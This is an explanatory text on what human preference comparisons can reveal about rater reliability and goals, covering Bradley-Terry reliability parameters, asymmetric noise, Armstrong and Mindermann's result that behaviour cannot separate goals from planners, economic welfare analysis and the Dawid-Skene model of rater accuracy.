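In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) estimate a separate β for each group of raters on each topic. They use 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on chatbot answers, with 14 groups of raters and 22 topics. They can make these estimates because they assume that every group has β = 1 on the first topic and that all groups and topics share a single reward, a weighted sum of 3,072 features that a language model computes from each answer.

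The estimate depends mostly on the shared reward, which rules out one of the two readings. If raters care less about every feature of an answer when the topic is tax law, the model will estimate lower competence there, because no other parameter can account for the difference. The second assumption is only partly a normalisation. Fixing one β would set the unit, but fixing all fourteen also assumes that the groups are equally reliable on the first topic.

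Accurate predictions of new choices wouldn't show that the rater's reward is the same on both topics. A model with the same weights on both topics and a β of 0.25 on tax law predicts exactly the same choices as one with a β of 1 and tax-law weights a quarter as large.

### Competence that varies by pair

Some pairs within a topic are harder to compare than others. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives the example of a professor shopping for a laptop. Two laptops that differ only in colour are easy to compare, while two that differ in brand, operating system, speed and storage are hard.

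If β can take a different positive value for each pair, the answers can't determine the relative distances between rewards either. With a known β, rewards of 100, 1 and 0 for programs A, B and C were ruled out. Now they fit the answers as well as 3, 2 and 0 do, with a β of about 0.01 for A and B, 2 for B and C, and 0.03 for A and C. Xing proves that, for raters with no default lean, any rewards that rank each pair the way the majority of answers does will fit the answers exactly if β for each pair is the log-odds divided by the difference between the two rewards.

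If the rater's reliability, β, can vary from pair to pair, the rater's error rate no longer shows how far apart two rewards are. The answers reveal only the order of the rewards, as they would if the rater never erred. Even recovering the order requires β to be positive on every pair. If β can be negative on some pairs, any set of rewards without ties fits any answers.

The answers can still show that β varies, however. Si discusses a family of economic models in which the probability of picking x over y is

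P(x over y) = F((u(x) − u(y)) / c(x, y)),

where u is utility, F is an increasing function that treats both options alike, and c is the difficulty of comparing the pair, so that 1/c plays the part of β. If c is the same for all pairs and the rater usually picks A over B and B over C, then A must beat C at least as often as either of these, because the gap between A and C is the largest. Rates of 90%, 90% and 60% break this rule. They are possible if A and C are hard to compare. With c free to vary, the only pattern the model excludes is a cycle, in which the majorities favour A over B and B over C but not A over C.

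An intermediate assumption is that difficulty behaves like a distance, so the difficulty of comparing A with C can't exceed the sum of the difficulties of comparing A with B and B with C. The rate at which A beats C must then be higher than the smaller of the other two rates, unless all three are equal. This again excludes 90%, 90% and 60%. Si warns that these tests need many repeated answers from the same person, because pooling people with different tastes can produce the same violations.

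An analyst who ignores variation in β between pairs may get the order wrong even when every majority is right. Xing constructs such a case with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. Suppose A beats B and C 60% of the time each, while B beats C 88% of the time because the difference between them is easy to see. With equally many answers on each pair, the Bradley-Terry model with a single β puts B at 1.11, A at 0.98 and C at 0. B ranks above A because it beats C so often. Keeping only the majority on each pair would give the right order here, although it wastes information when β is constant.

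Real votes show a mild version of this misfit. Xing analyzed 15,001 votes between 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers, to check whether the log-odds add up across pairs, as a single β requires. Measured by squared log-odds, 4.2% of the pattern fitted no set of scores, while sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average. The estimated excess was largest for coding prompts, where one would expect evaluation to take the most attention. But the votes mix many people and many prompts, which can also cause such a misfit, so they are weak evidence that β varies by pair.

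### Noise of unknown shape

All the models so far treat errors in both directions alike. Suppose instead that a rater compares programs x and y many times, feels some difference in value each time, and picks x if the difference is positive. With probability 0.75, the rater thinks of x's clean layout and feels that x is better by 1. With probability 0.25, the rater thinks of what happens if x fails and feels that x is worse by 7. The rater picks x 75% of the time, but the average difference is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 7 = −1, so y has the higher mean reward. The Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 would put x ahead by 1.1, and any other positive β would also wrongly rank x above y.

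A choice shows only which option felt better, while the mean difference in reward also depends on how much better it felt. A rater who picks x 99% of the time may still have a higher mean reward for y, if x is ahead by 1 in 99 of 100 cases and behind by 200 in the other.

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) states the general result that choices reveal no preference between any two options if the noise averages zero but may otherwise have any distribution, and a different one for each pair. The paper describes this result as well known to specialists but rarely stated. An analyst can therefore obtain any preference by choosing suitable noise. The paper cites a data set that favours alternatives to expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, if the analyst assumes that the noise is equally large in all choices. If the size of the noise may vary, the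 same data give no reason to abandon the standard theory.

Lopsided noise can arise naturally. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues consider a choice between a sure payment of 1 and a gamble that pays 20 with a chance of 1 in 20 and otherwise nothing. The person values an amount m at m^α, where α is their appetite for risk and varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4. They take the gamble when α is above 1, which is 40% of the time. They value the gamble 0.83 below the sure payment when α is 0.4, and 2.31 above it when α is 1.4. On average, they value the gamble 0.05 above the sure payment. An analyst who assumes symmetric noise would conclude that the person prefers the sure payment, because they choose it more often.

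One can object that the mean is the wrong target, because it treats a unit of utility in a bold mood as equal to a unit in a cautious mood. This is the same kind of step that went wrong in the sum over code and poems. If the reward gap is defined as the median felt difference instead, the majority is right by definition. But medians needn't add up. The median difference can put A above B, B above C and C above A, and then no single set of rewards can match all three medians.

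If the analyst keeps mean reward as the measure of value, symmetric noise makes it possible again to tell which option is better. Symmetry puts at most half of the felt differences between x and y above their mean. If that mean were zero or negative, x would win at most half of the choices, so a majority for x implies that x has the higher mean reward. The size of the gap remains unknown, because a 75% win rate for x fits a mean difference of 1 with some amount of noise and a mean difference of 100 with a hundred times as much. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, the analyst can rank options that the rater never compared. For example, if a third option z beats x less often than it beats y, x must be better than y.

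If the noise is symmetric, a rater picks the higher-reward option in each pair more often than not. A cycle in one rater's long-run majorities would therefore show that the noise is lopsided or that no fixed rewards lie behind the answers. The absence of a cycle doesn't rule out lopsided noise, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times as evidence about its shape.

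## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from the way decisions are made

If the noise in a rater's choices can take any form, the choices fit any preference. Habits, false beliefs, haste and systematic errors also affect how a person's values turn into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that if the analyst assumes nothing about this process, behaviour rules out no goal. More surprisingly, they show that preferring simple explanations, the usual remedy for this kind of problem, doesn't help.

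The setting is inverse reinforcement learning. A *policy* π names one action for each state, such as "offered A and B, pick B". A reward R gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. A *planner* p is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, so it contains all of a person's skill, bias and error. The pair (p, R) is *compatible* with π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with this planner and reward would act exactly as the observed person does. The analyst already knows π for every state, so further observation would add no information.

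The theorem is that every reward can be paired with some planner that produces the observed policy π. The proof uses the planner that returns π whatever the reward. If the rater always picks B, this planner picks B whether the rater loves working code, hates it or doesn't care. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward, and it rules out a planner only if no reward could make that planner produce π.

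Observing more tasks doesn't help here, as it did with Amin and Singh's maze, because a planner can ignore the reward in every maze. The gap also appears when the analyst works with probabilities. To learn from behaviour, one needs the probability of that behaviour under each reward, which is an average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p).

Without a prior P(p) over planners, the left-hand side is undefined. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be.

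### The same argument for comparisons

The theorem concerns fixed actions, so it must be adapted slightly to choice probabilities before it applies to preference data. Let T be a table of the long-run rates at which a rater picks each option over each other option. Let a rater model f be any rule that turns a list of rewards r into such a table. Then for every T and every r, some rater model gives f(r) = T, such as the one that returns T whatever the rewards are.

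In the earlier example, the rater's answers about programs A, B and C imply rewards of 3, 2 and 0 under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1. If any rater model is allowed, the same answers also fit rewards of 0, 2 and 3, or a reward of zero for all three programs.

The problem remains even if we exclude models in which the rater ignores the rewards, on the grounds that such a rater isn't judging anything. Xing's result on default leans implies that models in which the rater does respond to the rewards can have the same effect. With β = 1 and rewards of 0, 2 and 3 for A, B and C, leans of 3 towards A over B, 3 towards B over C and 6 towards A over C give the same choice probabilities. This rater would pick A more often if A improved, yet the data fit the reverse of the first ranking.

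### What a wrong guess can cost

An analyst who can't find the true reward might still hope to find a policy that does tolerably well under all the candidates. There is a limit to how well this can work. The *regret* of a policy is the return of the best policy minus the return of the policy in question, both measured by the true reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study an agent whose reward readings may be wrong in any way. They prove that every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest regret that any policy could have. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to inference from behaviour, with the human's possibly irrational policy in place of the faulty readings:

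max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

The proof pairs each reward with its reverse. Suppose the returns in some environment range from 0 to 10 and a policy earns 7, so its regret is 3. Under the reversed reward, the policy earns 3 and the best possible return is still 10, so its regret is 7. The two regrets add up to 10 for any policy, so at least one is 5 or more. An agent that maximises the first reward when the reversed one is true has a regret of 10, and hedging can reduce the worst-case regret only to 5.

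Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a house robot whose reward sensor gives its maximum reading when the robot stands in the shower. The water may have short-circuited the sensor. But if any fault is possible, the shower reading may instead be correct and the reading for baking cakes wrong, and the robot cannot tell which is the case.

The problem arises even with only two candidate rewards. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with two states, where each reward is positive in a different one. The best an agent can do is alternate between the states, which loses half of the attainable value under either reward. Likewise, an analyst who must choose between two programs with unknown rewards between 0 and 1 can do no better in the worst case than toss a coin, for an expected regret of 0.5. With three programs, the lowest worst-case expected regret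 rises to two thirds.

These are worst cases, and they treat the reversed and original rewards as equally likely. Anyone with a reason to think the reversed reward less likely can do better. This is worth trying because planners that ignore rewards, or errors that always cancel out, look contrived.

### Choosing the simplest explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because a program can do little better than list them. An analyst who follows Occam's razor would look for the compatible pair with the shortest program.

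Three pairs of planner and reward, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, are easy to build from any policy π. The first combines the *indifferent planner*, which returns π for every reward, with a reward of zero everywhere. The second combines the *greedy planner*, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward R_π that is 1 for the action π takes and 0 for any other. The third combines a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward with the reward −R_π.

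The reversal also works on a sensible pair. Define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so if (p, R) is compatible with the policy, (−p, −R) is too. For a rater who picks the readable but broken program B, the pairs give these accounts:

| Planner | Reward | Account of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks high reward but overlooks some bugs | High for working code | The rater wanted A and missed the bug |
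| Indifferent | Zero everywhere | The rater wants nothing and follows a fixed routine |
| Greedy | 1 for whatever the rater does | The pick was perfect, like every other pick |
| Reversed greedy | −1 for whatever the rater does | The pick was the worst possible, like every other pick |
| Negative of the first planner | High for broken code | The rater wants broken code but acts like a careless person who wants working code |

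The last row is the general form of the negative β in the previous section.

Each degenerate pair is at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair, because two short programs are enough to convert the simplest pair into the degenerate one. The first applies the planner to the reward, which yields the policy. The second builds the degenerate pair from the policy. The greedy planner, for instance, needs little more than a loop that compares the rewards of the available actions.

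How small depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if each of these three conversions, and the reversal of a pair, adds at most c to the complexity. In such a language, each degenerate pair is within c of the minimum. If the simplest compatible pair takes 1,000,000 bits and c is 500, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,500 bits. Because reversal also adds at most c, the complexities of (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ by at most c, so comparing them can't reliably distinguish a reward from its negative.

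"Within c" is a looser statement than it may seem, because under the usual simplicity prior each additional bit halves the probability of a hypothesis. A difference of 20 bits makes one hypothesis about a million times less likely than another. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, read the submitted version and asked for an upper bound on the constant, because the result shows little if the constant is large. The revised paper gives no number and requires only that c be intuitively low.

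This weakens the result less than one would expect, because differences of a few bits depend on an arbitrary choice of language. The reversed pair is slightly longer in a language that has a one-word command for picking the best action and needs a minus sign to pick the worst, and slightly shorter in a language with the opposite convention. Such a convention is a poor reason to conclude that a person does or doesn't want programs to work.

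### What remains a conjecture

Nothing so far shows that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. Both propositions would hold even if the sensible pair were the simplest of all and the degenerate pairs were a few hundred bits more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair isn't close to the simplest. They use "sensible" for pairs that agree with human judgements about rationality, and they see no way to formalise the term, since a formal definition would more or less solve the problem.

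They give three reasons. The first is that a sensible pair has to contain a great deal of detail about biases. One such bias is anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers affect people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair would have to capture the size of this effect and account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This reason is not sufficient as it stands, because the policy already contains every quirk of the person's behaviour and so is very complex too. The argument needs to show that the sensible pair contains much *more* than the policy.

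The second reason is that people disagree about what is rational, so picking out one sensible pair requires choices that the policy doesn't settle. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. In a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. If it takes 1,000 independent yes-or-no decisions to separate a policy's mistakes from its preferences, describing the sensible pair takes about 1,000 bits more than describing the policy. With c at 500, the sensible pair would then be more complex than the degenerate pairs. But nobody has counted these decisions, and a good theory of the mind might settle many of them at once.

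The third reason is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that extracts goals from behaviour and haven't found one. This is weak evidence, since many simple rules took a long time to find. The conjecture seems plausible to careful critics and supporters alike only as far as the second reason supports it. The NIPS reviewer at first called the assumption behind the conjecture strong and unjustified, but found it convincing after reading the reply to the reviews.

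If the conjecture is true, Occam's razor favours the wrong answer. In a short talk, Armstrong says that the simplest explanations tend to make humans fully rational, so that every decision anyone makes is the best one possible. If the conjecture is false, the razor may favour the sensible pair, but only by a small margin that depends on the language.

Someone who wants to serve a person's goals has to use the reward without the planner, but the planner-reward pairs compatible with the person's behaviour agree only on the behaviour they produce. The same argument seems to work against physics, because a physicist could replace laws and initial conditions with one "law" stating that the whole history of the universe happens as it does. But a physicist who only wants to predict events can use any split between laws and conditions that gives the right events.

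### Testing the premises

The most technical premise concerns the choice of language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the result fails in some languages, such as one in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair. Such a language does not help an analyst, who would already have to know the sensible pair to design it. But there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, so the premise rests on the judgement that ordinary languages can express these conversions briefly.

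Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If running time counts as well as length, the indifferent planner still does well, because it takes about as long to run as the policy. The greedy planner is slower, since it has to run the policy once for each available action, but a planner that can read the reward's program code can take a shortcut. Penalising only the reward's complexity favours the zero reward, and penalising only the planner's complexity favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes both, but not a mixture that is indifferent in some states and greedy in others. Rohin Shah, who introduced a repost of Armstrong's first article on the subject, notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and considers it only suggestive for the complexity penalties that machine learning uses in practice.

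A second premise is that every function from rewards to policies counts as a planner. In the discussion below that repost, one reader proposed accepting only planners that are quick to compute and much better than chance at achieving their reward. This excludes the indifferent and reversed planners but not the greedy one, which achieves R_π perfectly, so the reader also wanted the reward to be simple. The reader then noticed that this could still fail, because the simplest goals that explain much of what people do may be means to other ends. For example, an analyst might conclude that people want money for its own sake.

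Another reader tested these rewards against a single observation. That morning, the reader had picked up a knife in the kitchen and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves. The reversed rewards imply that the reader wanted the stabbing, and the zero reward implies indifference, so the reader argued that all of these could be excluded. Armstrong replied that particular rewards are easy to exclude, but that many others remain which are simpler than the sensible one. Excluding them all would require adding so much information that it would amount to writing the sensible reward by hand.

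If each yes-or-no label adds at most one bit, supplying 1,000 missing bits takes at least 1,000 labels. People who collect preference data by the tens of thousands can collect that many. The difficulty is that the labels must identify which choices were good. The sandwich counts as evidence only because everyone assumes the reader was right to prefer it, and people may not agree on the right choice between readable and efficient code.

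The third premise is that the only evidence is the policy, which includes what a person would say in reply to any question. If an analyst asks the rater who picked B, "Did you see the bug?", the answer is one more action, and it helps only if the analyst assumes that the rater is honest and remembers correctly.

The policy leaves out how the person arrives at an action. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house. Bob can beat it only with one unlikely hand, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and be judging by the cards, which make her likely to win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be judging by his confidence, which suggests that he will win. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same call. If we could read Alice's program and found that it estimates her chance of winning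 from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, we would conclude that she wants the money.

Knowing how a program works inside thus helps, but that knowledge needs interpretation. We have to assume that the label "chance of winning" in the program means what it appears to mean, and brains have no labels. Even a fully known program can leave it unclear what the agent wants. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, the first version of Armstrong's article, describes an agent that presses button 0 until someone else presses button X, and then switches to button 1. The agent may want to press button 0, in which case X is something like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press button 1, in which case X frees it from an annoying obligation. Or X may change which button gives it pleasure.

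A reader objected that the right answer is "none of these", because the agent has no more values than a pen with a retractable tip. The reader saw no reason to apply the framework to such things. Armstrong answered that many human values behave like this agent, because they shift in response to considerations of doubtful relevance. The objection seems right about the button-presser, which doesn't predict or compare anything, but it does little to resolve the problem for people. If some human behaviour comes from no fixed reward, that behaviour has no true split between goal and error, and the analyst has to choose one.

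### Normative assumptions and the limits of prediction

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't derive from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*. A normative assumption is about the reward, the planner or both, and it makes some planner-reward pairs that fit the behaviour more credible than others. One example is that raters choose the better program more often than the worse one. Another is that a rater who has seen the test fail judges better than one who hasn't.

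Setting the average reward to zero in a rater model is only a normalisation, but some other conventions are normative in this sense. Requiring β to be positive is one, because it determines which end of the ranking is good. Leaving out the default lean is another, because it means that whatever raters systematically favour counts as valuable, including comments that distract them from a bug. The ordinary reward model makes this second assumption and in that respect resembles the greedy pair, although it allows for random error.

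Choosing the model that best predicts behaviour is not a reliable way to learn the planner from data. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, explains why in an essay on what he calls the easy goal inference problem. In this problem, the analyst has unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

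The table already predicts perfectly, so better prediction can't solve the problem. With a perfect model of a person, a machine can imitate the person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, it also needs a model of errors that identifies which parts of the behaviour to discard, which is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". Two models of a rater may predict every pick equally well, even though one treats the rater's fondness for comments as a value and the other as a distraction.

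How much this matters depends on the purpose. A developer who wants a system to choose as the raters do needs no error model. But a system that perfectly imitated the programmers whom Kaufman and colleagues tested would accept about half of faulty assertions. Christiano expects simple error models to be good enough for narrow tasks that people do nearly rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He argues that the problem is hard, not impossible, and unlike Armstrong and Mindermann he offers no theorem. Later attempts to learn the planner from data also assume known answers or near-rationality.

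### How economists treat the same question

Economists traditionally infer what is good for people from what they choose, assuming that people choose rationally. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, argue that this inference can fail even if people are perfectly rational, because they may care about which options they had as well as what they got. Suppose someone always shares money when given the opportunity. They may enjoy giving, or they may give only to avoid guilt, in which case they would be happier if the opportunity had never come up. Their choices can't show which, because anyone choosing whether to have an option already has it.

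*Welfare and the Act of Choosing* argues that if guilt, pride or the effort of deciding affects a person, choosing something for oneself differs from receiving the same thing because someone else chose it. So even if people are rational, we still need assumptions that we can't test by observing their choices.

Kőszegi and Rabin are nevertheless more optimistic than Armstrong and Mindermann, because they think a reasonable assumption in one area can reveal mistakes that explain choices in another. Their example is a person who bets on coin tosses. After three heads in a row, she chooses a bet that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails over one that pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails. If she wants to maximize her average winnings, she must think tails has at least a 54% chance. After three tails she makes the mirror-image choice, and with no earlier tosses she bets as if the coin were fair.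 She evidently believes that a run of one side makes the other more likely, an error known as the gambler's fallacy.

Now the prizes are fruit. After three heads, she prefers four apples for heads and four oranges for tails to five oranges for heads and five apples for tails. She believes tails is due, so she is giving up a piece of fruit to get oranges in the case she expects, which means she likes oranges better than apples. An analyst who assumed that she believes the coin is fair would be puzzled that she wants less fruit. Kőszegi and Rabin thus recover both the mistake and the preference from her choices and the assumption that a dollar is worth the same to her whether the coin lands heads or tails.

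If we know her mistake, we can also tell when following her choices would hurt her. On the coin that has just come up heads three times, she takes the bet with an average payoff of $102.50. On a fresh coin with slightly smaller prizes, she would take a bet that averages $104.50. She would do better with the fresh coin, but she may well choose the old one because its prizes are larger and she thinks she can predict it.

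The inference here depends entirely on the assumption about money. Without it, one could suppose that she is rational and enjoys betting on tails after three heads, which would fit every choice. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge this. They prefer the gambler's fallacy because it is psychologically realistic and predicts what she will do in new situations, whereas the invented taste has to be adjusted after each observation. This is an argument from simplicity and scope. Armstrong and Mindermann show that such arguments are insufficient by themselves, but this one works better because the analyst has already ruled out strange tastes for money.

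Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid the question of hidden goals by defining a person's welfare in terms of their choices. An option x is *unambiguously chosen* over y if the person never chooses y when x is available, regardless of circumstances that shouldn't matter, such as how the options are ordered or presented. They prove that this relation has no cycles, and that no other criterion makes finer distinctions without sometimes overruling a choice. If a person's choices between two options conflict, the relation does not rank them.

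Suppose a rater picks program B when the code appears in plain text, but program A when the faulty line is highlighted. These choices don't unambiguously favour either program. Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to discard a choice as suspect if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. If the rater can't answer a simple question about the faulty line, the choice of B becomes suspect, and the remaining choice favours A. On this account, a mistake is a suspect choice that contradicts choices that aren't suspect.

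Asking the rater which of the two picks they stand by doesn't settle the conflict. Bernheim and Rangel treat the answer as just another choice, and giving it priority over the others requires a reason from outside the choice data. They discard choices when the person failed to process information. This criterion is also an assumption, but a modest one that others can check against evidence about attention or memory. It doesn't apply to a rater who understands the bug perfectly and picks B anyway.

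The approach also needs adjusting to handle noisy answers. If a rater picks A over C 95% of the time, they pick C the other 5%, so A is not unambiguously chosen over C if every pick counts. The analyst would first have to decide that the rare picks of C are mistakes, which is an assumption about how the rater makes decisions.

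## Estimating rater accuracy from agreement: the Dawid-Skene model

One person's choices don't show which of those choices were mistakes, but when several people answer the same questions, how often they agree is evidence of how accurate each of them is. Suppose three programmers judge whether each of many programs works. If two of them agree more often than either agrees with the third, we can infer, without running any of the programs, that the third is probably the least accurate. This inference requires that each program either works or doesn't, that the programmers err independently, and that on average they do better than guessing.

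Dawid and Skene developed the method for patient records in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). Doctors may record the same patient's condition differently, and often nobody knows which record is right. Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates anyway. According to the guide to Stan, a program for statistical modelling, the same model suits diagnostic tests, with each test treated as a rater.

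In the Dawid-Skene model, each item belongs to one of K classes. For programs, these might be "works" and "fails". The class frequency d(k) is the share of items in class k. Rater m has a *confusion matrix* A_m, a table whose entry A_m(x, k) is the probability that the rater answers x when the true label is k. A lenient rater, for example, might approve 95% of working programs and 40% of faulty ones. The model also assumes *conditional independence*: once we know the true label, one rater's error carries no information about another's. The probability that M raters give the answers x_1, …, x_M is then

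P(x_1, …, x_M) = Σ_k d(k) × A_1(x_1, k) × … × A_M(x_M, k).

If we don't know the true label, the raters' answers depend on each other, because raters all tend to approve programs that work. This dependence lets us estimate accuracy, since raters who guess agree only as often as chance predicts, and accurate raters agree more often.

### Alternating between labels and error rates

Anyone who knew the true labels could find the confusion matrices by counting, and anyone who knew the matrices could work out the probable labels. The algorithm that Dawid and Skene used, *expectation-maximisation* (EM), starts from a guess and goes back and forth:

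1. For each item j, set q_j(k), the probability that the true label is k, to the share of raters who answered k.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractional counts. The new d(k) is the average of q_j(k) over all items. The new A_m(x, k) is the sum of q_j(k) over the items that rater m labelled x, divided by the sum over all items that rater m labelled.
3. Update the probabilities with Bayes' rule: q_j(k) ∝ d(k) × Π_m A_m(x_mj, k), where x_mj is rater m's answer on item j.
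4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose half of the programs work, and the three programmers' current estimated accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70% on working and faulty programs alike. The first approves a program and the other two reject it. The odds that it works are 9 × 1/4 × 3/7 = 0.96, or a probability of 49%, so in the next round it counts as 0.49 of a working program and 0.51 of a faulty one. If the first programmer's accuracy were 91%, the odds would be 1.08, and that programmer's approval would outweigh the two rejections.

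Weighting raters in this way usually produces fewer wrong labels than a majority vote. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) compared the two on five sets of crowd labels. EM, started from majority votes, cut the share of wrong labels from 24% to 11% for bird species and from 27% to 16% for web page relevance, with smaller gains on the other three sets.

Each round of EM makes the observed answers more probable under the model, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones without being the best overall. In *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019), machine classifiers each labelled about half of a set of items from four classes. The majority vote was wrong on 4.8% of the items. EM was wrong on 66% when it started from the majority vote, and on 4.4% when it started from better estimates.

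The usual way to avoid getting stuck in a poor local minimum is to make the problem convex, because every local minimum of a convex function is also a global one. In *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation*, Shah and Zhou (2015) prove that no objective for estimating labels and abilities together is convex if it gives raters credit for answers close to the inferred truth and allows for raters who answer at random.

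### Three raters and two labels

Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, study a case that one can solve by hand. The true label G is +1 for half of the items and −1 for the other half. Rater i is right with probability p_i, whichever label is true. Define

θ_i = 2p_i − 1,

which is 1 for a rater who is always right, 0 for one who guesses, and −1 for one who is always wrong.

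Let V_i be +1 when rater i is right and −1 when rater i is wrong. The mean of V_i is p_i − (1 − p_i) = θ_i, and the rater's label is X_i = G × V_i. Multiplying two raters' labels gives

X_i X_j = G² V_i V_j = V_i V_j,

because G² is always 1. The unknown true label has dropped out. Since the raters err independently, the mean of V_i V_j is the product of the two means, so the mean product of their labels is

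C_ij = θ_i θ_j.

The analyst can observe C_ij directly, because it equals the share of items on which the two raters agree minus the share on which they disagree. Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of programs, raters 1 and 3 on 66%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%. The mean products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve rater 1 gives θ_1² θ_2 θ_3, and dividing by the third leaves θ_1²:

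θ_1² = C_12 C_13 / C_23 = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

If θ_1 is positive, it is 0.8. Then θ_2 = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and θ_3 = 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4. These three values correspond to accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%.

With two raters, the data determine only the product of their θ values. A mean product of 0.48 fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, 98% and 75%, or 100% and 74%. A third rater who guesses at random doesn't help, because C_13 and C_23 are then zero. The analyst needs at least three raters whose θ is not zero.

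Weak raters make the calculation unreliable. Bonald and Combes prove lower and upper limits on how many items it takes to estimate every θ to a given precision. If all raters have the same θ, the number grows roughly with 1/θ⁴. Raters who are right 55% of the time have a θ of 0.1, and raters who are right 75% of the time have a θ of 0.5, so the weaker raters require hundreds of times as many items. If each rater answers only half of the items, chosen at random, the number roughly quadruples, because any two raters then share only a quarter of the items.

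### The better-than-chance assumption

Reversing the sign of every θ leaves all the products unchanged. The agreement rates above therefore also fit accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, with every true label reversed. The programmers would then be good at recognising faulty programs but consistently call them working. Adding more items or raters would not rule this out.

Bonald and Combes exclude the solution with every sign reversed by assuming that the θs sum to more than zero, so that raters are better than chance on average. Individual raters may still be worse than chance. If the mean products are 0.48 for raters 1 and 2, −0.32 for 1 and 3, and −0.24 for 2 and 3, the θs are either 0.8, 0.6 and −0.4 or −0.8, −0.6 and 0.4. Only the first set has a positive sum, so rater 3 tends to be wrong. According to Shah and Zhou, some researchers instead assume that every rater, or one particular rater,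 is right at least half the time.

This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it plays the same role as requiring a positive β for a single rater. If it is false and three raters have true accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, they will appear to have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, and about 90% of the inferred labels will be wrong. Raters could be this inaccurate if someone had selected the programs they judge for looking better than they are.

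Researchers often build the assumption into a starting point or a prior. *VGGSounder* (2025), a set of labels for videos, fixes the labels of gold questions, whose answers are already known, and gives its in-house experts a prior equivalent to 50 correct answers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies the model to labels from only two language models, starting EM from 400 human labels and using a prior that favours correct answers. With only two raters, many solutions fit equally well, so the human labels and the prior largely determine which one EM reaches.

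### More labels and unequal errors

The hand calculation assumed that the two classes were equally common and that each rater was equally accurate on both. Real raters may approve too readily, and there may be more than two labels. Counting unknowns suggests that three raters can still be enough. With two labels and three raters, there are seven unknowns: one class frequency and two error rates per rater. Three raters can give eight combinations of answers, and because the probabilities of these combinations sum to 1, seven of them are independent. With two raters, there are five unknowns but only three independent probabilities.

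A theorem by Joseph Kruskal turns this suggestion into a proof. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, apply it to *latent classes*, which are hidden groups such as the true labels here. Each column of a confusion matrix lists a rater's answer probabilities for one class. Let I_m be the largest number such that any I_m columns of rater m's matrix are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If every class occurs and

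I_1 + I_2 + I_3 ≥ 2K + 2,

then the joint distribution of the three raters' answers determines the class frequencies and all three confusion matrices, up to the names of the classes.

The condition means that the three raters together must respond differently enough to the different classes. With two classes, I_m is 2 if the rater's answers depend on the class and 1 if they don't. Three informative raters therefore just meet the condition (6 ≥ 6), and it fails if one of them guesses. With five classes, the sum must reach 12. If two raters each have the maximum of 5, the third needs only 2. The third rater could then answer just "good" or "bad", as long as the probability of "good" is different for every class.

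The raters' answers don't determine which class gets which name. K classes can be named in K! ways, which is 2 for two classes and 120 for five, and all of them fit the answers equally well. With two classes, swapping the names gives the reversed θs.

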